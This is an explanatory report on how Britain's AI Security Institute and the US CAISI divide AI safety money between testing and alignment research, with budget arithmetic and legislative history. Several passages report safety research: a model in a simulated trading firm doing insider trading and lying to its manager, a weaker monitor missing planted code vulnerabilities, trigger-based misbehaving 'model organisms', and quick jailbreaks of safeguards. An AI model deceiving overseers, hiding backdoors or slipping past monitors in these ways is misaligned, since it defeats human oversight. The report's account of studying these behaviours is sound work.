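# Testing or alignment research: how governments divide their AI safety budgets

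## What counts as testing, and what counts as alignment research?

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. Governments can spend AI safety money on testing, which examines what AI systems can do and where they go wrong, or on alignment research, which looks for methods that make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) does both. Few public bodies publish how they divide the money, so anyone who wants the shares has to work them out from project descriptions, and the answer depends considerably on how one defines the two categories.

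### Four terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four techniques in an early account of its approach. Automated question sets test a model broadly but shallowly. In red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations test systems that plan over many steps and use tools like a web browser.

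Evaluation money pays for assessing what an AI system can do. One example is a cyber test range, a sealed-off computer network laid out like a real organisation's, where evaluators tell an AI agent to break in and record how far it gets. The institute's early cyber work was simpler. With the security firm Trail of Bits, it split an attack into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out, and scored language models on each one against expert performance. It concluded that the models of the day might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but this was based on experts' judgement, with no comparison group of people working unaided.

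Evaluation infrastructure is what evaluators need to keep running tests: staff, software, computing power, secure facilities, test sets, and agreements with developers for access to their models. One example is Inspect, a software package for running evaluations, which AISI uses for its own tests and has released for anyone to use. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* that he hoped Inspect would become a building block for other institutes and for academics. By the time AISI reviewed its first year, other governments and some leading developers were using it.

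Software of this kind stays useful once written. Access to models is less dependable, because AISI gets them before release only under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, recounts earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over.

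Alignment research looks for ways to make AI do what people intend without causing harm or escaping their control. This definition paraphrases the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund the institute leads. One grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, is designed so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The researchers will try it at a meaningful scale and then see whether this predictability gives practical control, for instance by steering training away from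 simpler, misaligned solutions. If this works, the project will produce a new way to train models, but it will not improve knowledge of the risks existing models pose.

Mitigation is the broadest of the four terms. It covers any measure that lowers a known risk, from a change in training to a delayed release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. One such safeguard is a monitor, a second AI model that checks the first one's work. The research group Redwood Research simulated one for the British institute by having a capable model write code with deliberate vulnerabilities and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed them about half the time.

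Some mitigations are neither evaluation nor alignment research, so a split between those two leaves them out. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, would use AI to detect and track biological threats, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026. The lab may well reduce a risk that AI makes worse, but it would not test or change the AI systems that add to that risk.

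### From a measurement to a lower risk

Testing a model does not by itself reduce the risk it poses. Suppose evaluators find that a new model can guide a beginner through a cyberattack. The developer might delay the release or restrict access, a minister might warn the operators of power stations, and a regulator with the necessary powers might step in. They can only choose among mitigations that exist. The evaluators should then test again, because a safeguard that looks sound may fail once people try to get round it.

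Evaluation money pays for testing at the start and end of this chain, and infrastructure supports both rounds. Alignment research contributes in the middle by adding to the mitigations the decision-maker can choose from. That research has to begin well before the decision, when nobody knows which model it will be needed for.

Neither kind of spending pays for the decision about how to act on test results, and accounts of that decision differ. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluations as tests whose results should lead to predefined actions. Under the UK government's much weaker definition, evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for deployment, and the AI Safety Institute takes no responsibility for anyone's release decisions. After a year, the institute claimed that its tests give governments an empirical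 basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners went some way towards fixing the response in advance. They agreed that frontier models (the most advanced ones) should not show certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations, but left the specific thresholds for later.

### Why the border is blurred

The same team, often within the same project, does both testing and alignment research, because researchers need tests to know whether a training method works, and they usually learn something about how to repair a safeguard by breaking it. Official categories reflect this overlap. The AI Security Institute files its research under a single heading, "Evaluations & Solutions", and its alignment programme covers both how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve that reliability.

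Scientific taxonomies separate testing from alignment research more clearly, but the two still overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts system evaluations and secure evaluation infrastructure under risk assessment, and covers the development of trustworthy systems in a separate chapter. But that chapter includes a part on verification, which means assessing whether a system works as specified and is therefore testing in the ordinary sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has one chapter on risk management practices and another on technical safeguards and monitoring, which is also a form of measurement.

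### A counting rule and four awkward cases

The rest of this report classes spending by its main product. Spending counts as evaluation if that product is a finding about a system, and as alignment research if it is a method for changing a system. Testing infrastructure counts as evaluation. If a project has both products and no published figure separates them, the whole sum is classed as mixed.

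When some spending is mixed, covering both testing and alignment research, the alignment share can only be given as a range. In a hypothetical budget of 100, with 60 for evaluation, 20 for alignment research and 20 mixed, the alignment share is between 20%, if all the mixed money went on testing, and 40%, if it all went on alignment research. A computing cluster that serves both kinds of work counts as mixed spending. This matters because the UK government expected both its evaluations and its safety research to depend on access to computing power.

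This rule somewhat overstates the alignment share. A filter that stops people from misusing a model counts as alignment because it changes the system, although it does nothing to make the model itself better behaved.

Tests for deceptive behaviour can count as either testing or alignment research. For the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, Apollo Research built a simulated trading firm and put a language model in charge of its portfolio. The model had been told that insider trading is illegal. It then received messages from a supposed colleague warning that the company might go bankrupt, and another message with an inside tip about a merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and it frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information. The AI Safety Institute presented this among its early evaluation work, but cautioned that a single demonstration doesn't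 show how likely such behaviour is in real use. The work could as easily be classed as alignment research, because deception is among the things alignment researchers most want to remove, and anyone developing a training method against lying needs a setting like this one to see whether the lying stops. Under the rule, it counts as evaluation because the 70% is a finding about a system. If a grant for a new training method paid for the same simulated firm, the cost would be counted with the grant, as alignment research.

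Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is harder to classify. An auditor can use it to look for something that doesn't show in the model's answers, such as a hidden objective, and an audit of a named model is evaluation. Araujo and colleagues mention interpretability-based evaluations among the research agendas behind AISI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. But a technique that locates a concept inside a model may also let researchers alter that concept, in which case it is a method for changing the system. A grant for better interpretability tools could lead to either use, so it counts as mixed unless the funder has stated a purpose.

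Researchers also deliberately train some models to misbehave, usually called "model organisms" by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. A team might train a small model to act well until a certain phrase appears and badly afterwards, and then check whether ordinary safety training removes the habit. The money pays for a training run, which looks like changing a system, but the team makes the changed model only to study it. If the study reports which tests catch the bad behaviour, its product is a finding, and it counts as evaluation. If it reports a training procedure that removes the behaviour, it counts as alignment research. A proposal to do both under one budget is mixed.

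AISI has always booked stress tests of safeguards as evaluation, and these tests do produce findings. In an early round with the company Faculty AI, users broke a language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. But when the UK government set out its priorities for evaluation in 2023, it put research on potential mitigations in the same strand as the study of current safeguards' limits. A budget line for "safeguards" may therefore include the design of new ones. Attacks count as evaluation and new designs count as methods, so the line is mixed if the accounts do not separate them. When a developer fixes a weakness at its own expense, the fix does not appear in the public budget.

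### Why the first institutes were built around testing

Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 26 October, the Prime Minister announced that an AI Safety Institute would follow, according to a letter from the minister responsible (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched at the Bletchley Park summit in early November. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Its job was to lead government work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and to provide environments in which researchers could test for emerging risks (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023, *At the Direction of President Biden*). Japan followed in February 2024.

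Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the first wave and describe each as a government body with technical staff, a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their functions are research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the core of all three. But when the study appeared in October 2024, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development of its own.

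The British case for starting with tests was partly that they should be independent. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Another argument was that some tests, such as those on weapons, require very sensitive knowledge. Variengien and Martinet (2024) likewise note in *AI Safety Institutes* that only authorised government bodies may be able to run such tests. Ministers also thought that they could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand. Araujo and colleagues add that test results gave officials in different countries a shared language for cooperation. An institute without legal powers can still produce information, as long as developers give it access to their models.

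The British plan included research on safer systems from the start, as a second function alongside testing. The UK government wrote that evaluations "alone are not sufficient" and promised to support new approaches to safer AI that others were neglecting. Some outside researchers still thought the institutes relied too heavily on tests. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute described its work as conducting research and developing and testing mitigations.

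People disagree about how much of the money should go to testing and how much to alignment research. Those who would put testing first share the AI Safety Institute's 2024 view that a government worried about a risk should measure it, because without measurements it has no empirical basis for deciding whether to act. Those who would give alignment research more agree with the Alignment Project that current methods of training and controlling AI are likely insufficient for future systems. On this view, a government might measure a danger precisely and still have no adequate remedy.

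## How does Britain divide its money?

The British government publishes AISI's total budget, but not how it is split between testing and alignment research. The published figures are consistent with an alignment share of roughly a tenth to a third. The range is this wide mainly because AISI doesn't disclose how many of its own staff work on alignment. A simple calculation that gives 41% is unreliable because it compares sums that aren't comparable.

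### AISI's budget since 2023

Britain first funded this work in 2023, with £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute (AISI). This was a starting sum, not an annual budget. AISI now receives £66 million per financial year, according to its *About* page.

The next figure, £240 million, comes from the June 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The UK government (2025) promised AISI this sum as part of a package "over the SR period", which probably means four years, at an average of £60 million a year. AISI was then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and in its annual report DSIT (2026) includes the £240 million in its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30. The period could also be three years, at £80 million a year, because the review set capital budgets up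 to 2029–30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29. The £60 million average is slightly less than the £66 million AISI gives, even before inflation, though AISI may not spend the money evenly.

AISI's annual funding adds up to £240 million over four years, about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion that DSIT had for research over the same period. Press reports can make AISI sound richer than it is. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, as if these were separate sums.

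In 2026, before DSIT could spend the money, Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the department and began setting up a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that peers in the House of Lords asked what would happen to science funding in the meantime. One peer, Lionel Tarassenko, said any such organisation would take 12 months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, and asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum.

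### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the UK "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks through its testing and research". AISI is to test new AI systems and develop technical standards to mitigate risks. The Treasury reserved none of the money for alignment research and did not mention it in connection with AISI. The "research" could include alignment, but spending the entire sum on testing would also fit the Treasury's description.

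The Treasury also didn't say how many years the £120 million covers, although in the same announcement it gave the AI Economics Institute £23 million "over the next three years". If the new money covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI will have £360 million in all, or £90 million a year. An existing alignment share of 15% would then fall to 10% if AISI spent all the new money on testing, or rise to 43% if it spent it all on alignment research.

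Ministers have expressed support for alignment research without giving a figure for its funding. One minister told the House of Lords that AISI was looking closely at alignment and that this was "something we are supporting in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Most of the new security money went to neither testing nor alignment research. The technology trade association techUK, which had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget, put AI security spending at over £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026). AISI's £120 million is about 29% of that. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems. All three are the kind of mitigation that falls outside the split between testing and alignment research. The Budget also included £40 million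 for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

A British minister can spend money meant to address AI risk in at least three ways, and in October 2026 the largest share went to defending the country against AI-enabled harm.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest block of British alignment money. It opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), the first partners included the Canadian institute, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. They also included two British public bodies: UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money, and the Advanced Research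 and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk projects. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits, and private investors were to fund commercial ideas. It is unclear whether the £15 million includes the credits.

By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million, and AISI awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several smaller funders also joined, but the government did not say how much each gave, so roughly £6.4 million of the growth has no published source. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at about £450,000.

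The fund aims to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Both aims appear in *Our priority research areas*, where the AI Security Institute asks for projects that develop mitigations. The first is usually called control, and it is less ambitious than the second because it assumes that alignment may fail. Both count as alignment research under the counting rule. Some grants will surely also produce tests, so treating all £27 million as alignment money gives a generous estimate.

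The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the selection quickly. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave researchers six weeks to submit an expression of interest, with a deadline of 10 September, and AISI planned to tell them the outcome a week later. Shortlisted researchers then worked with a research sponsor for four weeks to develop a full application, and AISI aimed to decide in November. An advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter guides the fund. AISI's alignment team can advise researchers throughout a project, so grants may also use staff time that isn't counted in the £27 million.

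In February the government promised a second round of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* for the summer of 2026, and in March the institute (AISI) was still telling researchers to expect one, but it did not open. By August AISI was saying on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the site, where it also describes the £27 million as awarded in the first round, so little or nothing may be left for a second. The £120 million arrived two months later, and the Treasury did not say whether any of it would be used to reopen the fund.

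This makes the Alignment Project look more like a single large payment than a permanent budget line, and a grant programme can lapse without anyone deciding to cut it. Testing is more secure because AISI's own staff do it and their salaries come out of the annual budget.

### Smaller programmes

AISI has two other grant schemes, and neither is easy to classify as testing or alignment. The UK government (2025) launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million for research on AI misuse, the protection of critical systems and similar topics. Projects can receive £50,000 to £200,000 each, so the fund can support between 25 and 100 of them. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes the purpose as developing "AI tools, evaluations, and mitigations", so the whole £5 million counts as mixed.

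Applicants to the Challenge Fund should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition economists call additionality. The debate over splits could give it more attention, because it matters at least as much as the size of a share. Spending £5 million on research that a company was about to fund anyway produces no extra research. AISI pays these grants monthly in arrears, against milestones, which lets it check whether the work happens but not whether it would have happened without the grant.

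The Systemic AI Safety Grants came first. The government announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and AISI has since chosen 20 projects. The projects study what happens when AI spreads through financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, and how society can withstand failures there. AISI doesn't give the scheme's total funding on its grants page. Most of this work is about society's resilience, so it counts as neither testing nor alignment research.

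ARIA runs a separate programme called Safeguarded AI. When the Alignment Project launched, ARIA's Nora Ammann said she looked forward to working with it on "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances" for advanced AI, which would complement ARIA's programme. Such assurances would come from proofs about a system's behaviour, whereas ordinary evaluations only sample that behaviour. The programme could include a good deal of alignment research, but the amount can't be worked out from ARIA's budget totals, which cover every subject the agency funds. DSIT recorded £152 million of spending by ARIA in 2025–26 and planned £1.2 billion over the following four years. A share calculated for AISI alone therefore understates what the British state as a whole spends on alignment. If ARIA spent a hypothetical £10 million a year on alignment, an AISI share of 15% would become a national share of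 about 26%.

### Who works on what inside AISI

AISI's own teams are the largest gap in the accounts. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and lists seven examples of its research areas. Three are mainly evaluation by the counting rule:

- cyber misuse, which covers how much AI can help with cyberattacks;
- autonomy, which covers whether AI systems can do AI research, copy themselves or evade control;
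- human influence, which covers how AI could sway people's views.

Alignment and control lean towards alignment research, although the alignment work includes some measurement. Safeguards research is a mix of testing and alignment research. The seventh area, societal resilience, is about how society adapts to AI, so much of it is neither.

These lists don't show how AISI divides its money, because a heading doesn't show how many people work under it, and AISI's *About* page gives no headcount or budget for any area. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) summarises AISI's May 2025 agenda as three priorities: risk areas, better evaluations, and alignment and control. Counting one priority out of three as 33% of the budget, or two areas out of seven as 29%, would assume that every heading gets equal funding. A cyber team that builds test ranges and runs agents through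 them for weeks may cost several times as much as a small group of theorists.

Many of these people clearly work on testing. DSIT's annual report credits the institute with testing more than 30 advanced models, developing evaluation software and reaching access agreements with the major developers. The department chose which achievements to include, so the list is some evidence of its priorities, but not of how much each activity cost.

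### Working out the share

The Alignment Project's £27 million and AISI's £66 million a year are not directly comparable. The £66 million covers one year, while research grants often run for longer, and much of the £27 million came from partners rather than AISI's budget. Simply dividing the first sum by the second gives 41%, which is too crude for these reasons.

The table shows the Alignment Project's money as a share of £66 million a year, depending on how long the grants last and whose money is counted. The share depends heavily on the length of the grants, which neither the launch announcement nor the award announcement gives. Three years is a reasonable guess for academic research.

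| Money counted | Spent in one year | Spread over two years | Spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fund (£27m) | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Without OpenAI's contribution (£21.4m) | 32% | 16% | 11% |
| Only the sum at launch (£15m) | 23% | 11% | 8% |

The British public contribution is roughly £15 million at most. The AI Security Institute (AISI) attributes the rise to £27 million to new partners, so little of the increase is likely to be British public money. The original £15 million also included contributions from Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian institute and others, so AISI's own contribution is probably less than that, unless it later added more without announcing it. Money from UKRI and ARIA is public and British but does not come from AISI's budget.

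The partners' £12 million can count as alignment spending, but it then belongs in the total too. That makes the one-year figure £27 million out of £78 million, or 35%.

There is also a case for using the four-year budget, because the second round has not appeared. If AISI ran no further alignment grants before 2030, the £27 million would equal 11% of its £240 million, and the £15 million would equal 6%. The comparison is inexact, because AISI made the awards in February 2026 and the four-year budget began that April, but it shows how far the share falls if the fund turns out to be a one-off.

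All of this leaves out AISI's own researchers, who may well cost more than the grants. Call the grant money that AISI itself pays each year *g*, in millions of pounds, and the fraction of the remaining budget that supports in-house alignment and control work *s*. Then

alignment share = [*g* + *s* × (66 − *g*)] ÷ 66

Suppose *g* is 5, which is the launch money spread over three years. If in-house alignment and control work takes a tenth of the remaining £61 million, alignment's share of the budget is 17%. If it takes three tenths, the share is 35%, and in-house work receives £18.3 million a year, more than three times the grants. Without staffing figures, even the exact length of every grant would not show whether alignment gets a sixth of the budget or a third.

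It is also unclear whether AISI's grants are part of the £66 million or additional to it, but this makes little difference. If they are additional, the two results are 16% and 35%. The Challenge Fund could matter slightly more, adding about eight percentage points if all £5 million went to alignment research in a single year, but its stated purpose makes that very unlikely.

Including computing power could change these estimates substantially. AISI has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, more than twenty times its annual budget, but it doesn't say how much time it uses on them or for what. Running a large model through thousands of test tasks takes a lot of computing, as does training models to try out an alignment method. If AISI uses 2% of that £1.5 billion in computing over four years, its share is worth £7.5 million a year, more than the £5 million assumed for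 grants.

Four numbers would settle most of the question of how Britain divides its money: how much AISI itself paid into the Alignment Project, how long the grants last, how many staff work in each research area, and how much computing each area uses. The Treasury would also have to say which years the £120 million covers. Until then, a claim that Britain spends 14% or 41% of its AI safety money on alignment is a claim about the Alignment Project, and anyone who quotes either figure ought to mention the assumption behind it.

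### What pooling buys, and what it may cost

The partners' contributions make the split harder to calculate, but they also raised the Alignment Project's funding from £15 million to £27 million in about seven months. The partners also provide resources that a government finds hard to buy quickly. Amazon's credits let academics run experiments that their universities couldn't afford, and researchers can get credits for using commercial models. The Canadian and Australian institutes can support alignment research without each building a selection process and a team of advisers.

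There is also an intellectual case for pooling. OpenAI's Mia Glaese argued in the UK government announcement that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone, and that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". When the fund launched, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had called alignment urgent and under-resourced. If he is right, an extra £12 million for outside researchers is worth having, even if some of it comes from the companies whose systems raise the safety concerns.

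AISI tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies now help pay for its main grant programme. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. AISI might soften a report to avoid losing a funder, or favour research that suits one. Even without proof that either has happened, the arrangement gives critics a reason to doubt favourable results for these companies' models, and AISI's testing depends on people trusting its results.

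Nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI or any other company has used its money this way. Spread over three years, OpenAI's contribution would be less than 3% of AISI's annual budget, and it pays for outside grants, not for the people who run the tests. AISI depends on the companies far more for access to their unreleased models than for money. The companies provide this access voluntarily and could withdraw it. AISI depended on it before the Alignment Project began and would still do so if every company left the project.

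The risk that companies will influence the choice of research topics seems more serious, because it would be harder to notice. A company could prefer research that improves its next product to research into whether its whole approach is safe. AISI runs the application process, which is some protection. But according to the Alignment Project's website, the "coalition of funders" may consider higher-value projects in future, which suggests the partners have at least some say in what the fund does. The announcements don't show which partners paid for which projects. If AISI published that information, along with each partner's contribution and any part it played in the selection, outsiders could check whether company money went to topics that suited the companies.

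Pooling also raises the question of whether the contributed money is new funding for outside research. OpenAI described its support as a complement to its internal alignment work. Outside researchers gain a good deal if the £5.6 million is extra, but if OpenAI would otherwise have given the same amount directly to universities, the main change is that the money now passes through a British fund. Conversely, a state grant may pay for research that a profitable company would have funded for its own reasons.

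The government seems comfortable with more corporate support. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, alongside £100 million of public money. Credits cost a company less to provide than their list price, so the two sums aren't directly comparable. Even so, the lab will rely on its corporate partners much more than the Alignment Project does.

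## How do the United States and other governments divide theirs?

The US government pays for testing and for alignment research through different agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models and gets $10 million a year from Congress. Most American public money for alignment research comes from science and defence agencies with far larger budgets, whose totals don't show how much goes to alignment. The share that Canada, the European Union and several Asia-Pacific governments spend on alignment can't be worked out reliably.

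### CAISI's $10 million

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 (October 2023 to September 2026), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget did not keep up with inflation over that time, while the models became far more capable.

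The $10 million for 2026 was a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the spending deal, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. If CAISI received the full amount, it had 18% of the $55 million minimum and about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion. The other $45 million counts as mixed under the counting rule, because measurement science produces tests while the research could produce almost anything.

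The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology, lent CAISI $10 million over two years on top of its money from Congress. This brought CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A third of that year's funding was therefore temporary, and CAISI will have less to spend later if it has to repay the loan out of its normal budget. The British institute still had almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

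None of these accounts gives a share for alignment research, but CAISI is clearly a testing body first. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, the 2026 deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities. CAISI has people who could do alignment research. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes the centre as doing both testing and research. The budget is small enough that even a few alignment researchers would take up a noticeable share, since each $1 million spent on alignment research would be about 7% of CAISI's 2026 money.

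American officials have mostly argued about whether CAISI should concentrate on testing or on standards. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said CAISI should focus on standards because that is what NIST is good at. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, stressed model evaluation, which he said would give the regulators of individual industries a "regulatory toolbox" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). By July, Kratsios was also telling the House that CAISI needed resources for testing and evaluation. A Senate bill, S. 3952, similarly places CAISI under a title on voluntary standards, metrics, evaluation tools and testbeds. Neither Kratsios nor Obernolte proposed in these exchanges that CAISI fund alignment research.

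### $20 million or $100 million?

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation law sets the agency's purpose and how much Congress may give it. An appropriation law then provides the money, which can be far less than the authorised amount for years.

Obernolte's bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a permanent legal basis, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. If it appropriated the full amount, CAISI would receive $120 million over six years, which is less than AISI's budget for two years.

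Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. The bill left the committee with the figure still at $20 million.

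Transformer gives a different explanation, citing two people familiar with the discussions. It reports that a procedural rule stopped the funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them, because the bill could not exceed a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Roll Call and FedScoop both report that Obernolte did offer the amendment, so Transformer is probably wrong about that detail, but the ceiling could still be why he gave up on it. If so, the $20 million reflects a budget rule and is weak evidence of how much testing the committee thought the country needed.

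The $100 million also appears in the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would also expand CAISI's role to include licensing and overseeing independent organisations that audit AI models, so some of the extra money would pay for supervising tests done by others. If developers paid the auditors, a split based on government spending alone would understate how much testing was going on.

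CAISI may also need time to turn more money into more tests. Kratsios told the House that it is hard to recruit evaluation experts who could earn much more in private companies. H.R. 9363 caps the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI can hire, and Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove that cap too. With ten times the budget and a fixed number of specialists, the centre would have to spend much of the increase on computing power, contractors or grants. Grants could go to alignment researchers, but nobody in the committee debate seems to have suggested this.

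None of this had become law by late November 2026. Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by 17 September none of the bills that had cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor. Obernolte suggested that Congress could combine them for a vote in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that he still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January, and gave CAISI's proposed funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. That matches the sum in the broad draft, so it doesn't show that the Science Committee approved an increase.

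The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and may write their own version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package with safety rules for the most advanced models, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes cover incident reports, disclosure and audits. These duties for companies would increase demand for testing but provide no public money for alignment research.

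### The fiscal 2027 appropriation

On 12 November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee released its Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which will fund CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal source of grants for university computer science. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and $8.8 billion for the NSF. It includes AI among several fields in which the money should keep the United States at the forefront, but does not mention CAISI or alignment research.

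The committee may still have funded CAISI even if a summary does not mention it. In 2026, CAISI's $10 million appeared in the explanatory statement, the longer document that sets out how agencies should spend the totals in a bill. The opening of the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research at NIST and the NSF, alongside quantum computing and weather research, as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". That could include safety research as well as work on making models faster.

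The House and the Senate are also far apart on funding for the agencies around CAISI. The House bill provides $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programmes, excluding local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI takes up half a percent of NIST's budget, so it could easily gain or lose a few million dollars while negotiators settle differences of hundreds of millions.

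Congress had passed no regular spending bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap law signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December. It keeps military construction largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis reported in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If the same holds for CAISI, it has been spending at a rate of $10 million a year, or about $2 million for the ten weeks to 11 December. By mid-November the Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said whether the committee would meet to debate its bills (The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)). The enacted figure was therefore still the 2026 one, and the $20 million and $100 million were both proposals.

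### Where American alignment money comes from

The NSF is probably the most important civilian source. On its page *Super Intelligence*, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, it calls itself "a major federal funder" of AI research. Its clearest safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, began in 2023 as a $20 million partnership with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. It paid academics to study how a system that learns from data can stay safe in conditions its designers did not foresee. Much of this work counts as alignment research under the counting rule because it produces ways to build systems, although some projects also developed tests. Spread over two years, the programme's funding would have been about as large a year as CAISI's appropriation, but the government contributed less than that because part of the money was private.

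Beyond that programme, the NSF also funds interpretability, robustness and formal verification through ordinary computer science grants, usually without an "AI safety" label. Working out the total would mean reading thousands of award descriptions and deciding which ones count. The total could completely change the American split, because the NSF is so much larger than CAISI. Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. If 0.17% of that went to alignment research, it would equal CAISI's entire $15 million, including the loan.

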